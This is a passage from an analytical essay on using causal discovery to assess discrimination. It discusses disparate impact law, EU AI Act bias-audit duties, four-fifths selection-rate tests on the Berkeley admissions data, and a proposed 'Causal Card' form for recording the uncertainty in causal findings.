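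This legal requirement is hard to apply because an outcome can have several but-for causes. In the second version of the diploma example, dropping the diploma requirement would cut the gap from 15 points to 9, and equal schooling would remove it, so the requirement and the difference in schooling are both causes. A neutral practice has unequal effects only where the groups already differ in some way, so a court that dismissed every claim involving an external factor would dismiss almost every claim. A more workable reading is that plaintiffs must estimate how much the gap would shrink without the practice. A causal graph can help estimate this and predict the effects of an alternative practice, if there are data on how people fare under different practices.

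The opinion also treats disparate impact as a way to detect intentional discrimination rather than as a wrong in itself. This shifts attention from indirect effects to direct ones. Learned graphs are poorly suited to detecting intent, because a direct edge can appear when a mediator was not recorded, and the edge is not evidence of motive.

A case now before the US Supreme Court concerns the reverse problem, alleged intent to discriminate without an obvious gap in outcomes. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports that parents in Maryland say a race-neutral policy for selective schools was meant to disadvantage Asian American students. A court dismissed the case because these students were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. The justices will consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional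 discrimination.

Whether a policy disadvantages a group may depend on what the policy is compared with. A group that makes up 40% of applicants and receives 40% of places shows no gap, but if it would have received 50% under the previous policy, the new one reduced its share by 10 percentage points. Causal discovery on records from the new policy alone could not reveal that reduction.

### EU duties and audits of selection rates

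The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. It does not prescribe a causal method. The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the duties on high-risk systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit.

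The amendment matters for causal discovery mainly because it lets more organisations collect sensitive data such as ethnicity. No algorithm can find an effect of ethnicity in records that omit it, and EU data-protection law restricts the use of such data. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use it in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that deploy those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, where strictly necessary.

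One condition in Article 4a of the EU AI Act is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be sufficient. There is a good case that a causal audit meets this condition. Binkyte and colleagues suggest substituting synthetic records for confidential ones, but concede that synthetic records cannot support formal causal identification. An algorithm run on them can recover only the dependences that their generator reproduced.

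People who suspect discrimination have less access to evidence. Binkyte and colleagues explain that the Act's right to an explanation covers the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, which is far less than a causal analysis needs. It also applies only to people the decision has significantly affected, and a rejected applicant may have no way of knowing that bias was the reason. The European Commission withdrew a proposed liability directive that would have let claimants request more evidence.

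Some audit rules require only selection rates. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools, enforced since 2023, require auditors to compare rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978 generally treat a rate below four fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. In October 2026, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the US employment regulator was close to withdrawing the guidelines.

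Such ratios are easy to calculate and check, but using them does not avoid the causal question. At Berkeley, the women's overall admission rate was 68% of the men's, which fails the four-fifths test. In department A, the test fails in the other direction, because the men's rate was 75% of the women's. An auditor still has to decide whether to split the applicants by department.

### Causal Cards

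*Causal Humility* proposes a way to keep such choices attached to a finding as it passes from analysts to auditors and managers. The paper focuses on what it calls causal authority, the weight an institution gives to a causal explanation when assigning responsibility or approving a system. A summary for management can easily turn "no path from race was identified in this graph" into "race has no effect."

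The proposed remedy is a Causal Card, a form with six components. The entries below apply it to Berkeley.

| Component | Possible entry for Berkeley |
|---|---|
| Decision context and fairness claim | Committees in the six largest departments treated women worse than men who applied to the same department |
| Causal representation | Gender → department → admission, with or without gender → admission; learned by PC and GES, with the time order assumed |
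| Consequential assumptions and omissions | Nothing unrecorded influences both department and admission; no data on qualifications or state of residence |
| Stability and contestability | PC keeps the direct edge at 0.01 and removes it at 0.001; GES omits it; the estimated direct effect is +7.1 points in women's favour, or zero |
| Epistemic status | Assumption-sensitive |
| Governance response | Obtain data on qualifications and residence; do not certify the admissions as fair |

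A claim's status is "stable" if it holds up across the plausible alternatives, "assumption-sensitive" if it depends on a disputable choice, and "unresolved" if it lacks enough support either way. *Causal Humility* applies these terms to specific claims, not whole graphs, and sets no numerical thresholds for them. The Berkeley claim is assumption-sensitive because, although neither graph shows women at a disadvantage, a hidden cause such as residence could be concealing one.

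The paper's example, based on the three conflicting graphs of Adult, does not quite follow this rule. It puts race, sex, age and marital status on one card with the status "assumption-sensitive / unresolved". Separate cards would be more informative, because the algorithms' results conflict in different ways for each attribute.

A bigger gap, which the paper acknowledges, is that it has no general rule for which alternative graphs count as plausible. For example, adding the two-bin version of the Berkeley table to the card would make the finding look far less stable, although there is no good reason to use bins when the full table is available. The card should therefore also record why the analyst included or excluded each alternative. *Causal Humility* also says it did not test the cards with analysts, auditors or the people affected by decisions, so nobody knows whether the cards would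 prevent overconfident claims or simply add paperwork.

### Acting without certainty

An institution could misuse this kind of caution. *Causal Humility* warns that organisations may play down uncertainty when they want approval for a system, and emphasise it when they want to put off fixing one. The risk is serious because almost any causal claim from observational records depends on some disputable assumption, so a company that promised to act only on stable findings would rarely have to act.

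The paper argues that the response should also depend on how severe and reversible the harm is and what alternatives exist. That is sensible, but it gives a reluctant institution a lot of room to avoid acting. It is more practical to ask whether the uncertainty affects the decision at all. In the earlier loan example, the total effect of marriage depended on the direction of the arrow between marriage and employment, but the direct effect was 10 percentage points either way. If the lender has no lawful reason to consider marital status, it should stop doing so without waiting to learn the arrow's direction.

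Courts have also sometimes held uncertainty against an institution that had the means to resolve it. In *Danfoss* (1989), women could not tell how their employer set their wages. The EU's Court of Justice held that if women earned less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its pay system was not discriminatory. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the prison service for using risk-assessment tools on Indigenous prisoners without checking that they were accurate for that group, despite long-standing concerns. The prisoner who brought the case did not have to prove how the tools would have scored him if he were not Indigenous.

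Acting on a finding of discrimination can also create legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion test because white candidates had done better. The US Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. A learned graph that changes with the threshold would hardly provide that basis. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and regards even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. A US employer with an unresolved finding takes less legal risk if it first collects the missing data and checks whether the disputed requirement predicts job performance, since neither step changes how it treats any applicant.
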